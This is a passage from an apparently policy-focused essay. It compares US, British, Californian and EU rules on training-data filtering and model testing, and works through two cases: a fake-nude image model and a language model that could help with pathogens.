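|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms that host them | Publication and removal |
| British measures against tools for making abuse images or fake nudes | People who make or supply the tools | Creation and supply of a tool |
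| British provisions for testing models | Developers and child-protection organisations | Testing before or after release |
| Frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers of the most capable models | Development and release |

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law does not regulate the models that produce these images.

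In 2025, the British government also introduced legislation against AI tools designed to make child abuse images, and in December it announced a ban on tools for making fake nudes. Developers could break the law by checking whether a model can produce abuse images, so in November 2025 the government proposed provisions that would let it authorise developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. The proposal did not make testing compulsory.

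California's law, SB 53, deals with much larger harms. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer must follow its framework, but it decides which protections to use, such as filtering its data, running classifiers on a hosted model, or both. The New York and Illinois laws also rely on published frameworks.

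None of these measures appears to require data filtering. The EU's code of practice comes closer, because its safety chapter lists filtering training data as one way to reduce risk, but the code is voluntary and signatories can choose other methods. The AI Act itself requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate, for systems it classes as high-risk, but that rule is meant to keep systems secure rather than to keep dangerous knowledge out of them.

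Criminal law indirectly requires one kind of filtering. Child abuse images are illegal to possess, so a curator who finds them in a dataset has to remove them, as LAION did. No comparable rule requires curators to remove a lawful article about a virus.

### A model used to undress a classmate

A pupil can take a classmate's photograph from their school's Instagram page and use a downloadable model to make a fake nude picture of her. The classmate could have altered her own photographs in advance, but her school, friends and relatives also post pictures of her, and one unaltered photograph is enough. It would be unreasonable to make her responsible for preventing this.

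The model's developer could have removed sexual images from the training data with little effect on most legitimate users. Someone could still restore the model's ability to generate such images by fine-tuning it. The pupil probably wouldn't do this himself, but he might find an app whose maker had already done it. The app's maker knows what the product is for, which makes a ban on such tools easier to justify than a general restriction on image models. If the maker is abroad, a court may find it easier to reach app stores and payment companies.

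The Take It Down Act helps once the picture is on a platform, but the platform has 48 hours to remove it, and the picture can spread through a school in that time. The platform also can't delete copies that other pupils have saved on their phones. The pupil who made the picture is still responsible for it, though punishing him doesn't undo the harm to her.

A duty that covered only rich companies would miss small, free models that can also make convincing pictures, so the duty should depend on what a model can do. Before publishing an image editor's weights, any developer could reasonably be required to check, within the law on testing, whether the model undresses people. If it does, the developer should fix it or offer it only through a service with working filters. Older models like Stable Diffusion 1.5 would stay in circulation, so bans on tools and rules on removal would still be necessary.

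### A model able to assist with pathogens

In the pathogen case, the potential victims have published nothing they could protect, and the biologists want people to read their article. A rule that takes effect after the harm is of little use when the harm could be an epidemic, so prevention has to come from developers, operators and the people who control the most dangerous data.

A rule aimed at a few large companies makes more sense for general-purpose language models than for models that make fake nudes, because a small model is much less likely to give useful help with a weapon. These companies can also afford the filtering. Those that only offer a hosted model can combine filtering with classifiers and give approved virologists broader access.

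The developer of a downloadable model cannot meet its duty by filtering the training data alone, because an attacker who already has the relevant papers can easily undo the filtering. The developer should therefore test the model as an attacker would use it, after fine-tuning it on the filtered-out material and with relevant papers in the prompt. If the model then gives dangerous help, the developer should not release the weights. Withholding them would deprive honest researchers of an open model, so the threshold for danger should be public and someone outside the company should check the result.

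California's law also leaves a gap because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 each needed less than 3% of that, and their developers chose to leave out viral data. A rule for such models could depend on whether the training data includes detailed measurements of dangerous viruses, regardless of how much computation the training takes. It would apply to university laboratories with small budgets, which would need help from their funders or from the databases that supply the measurements.
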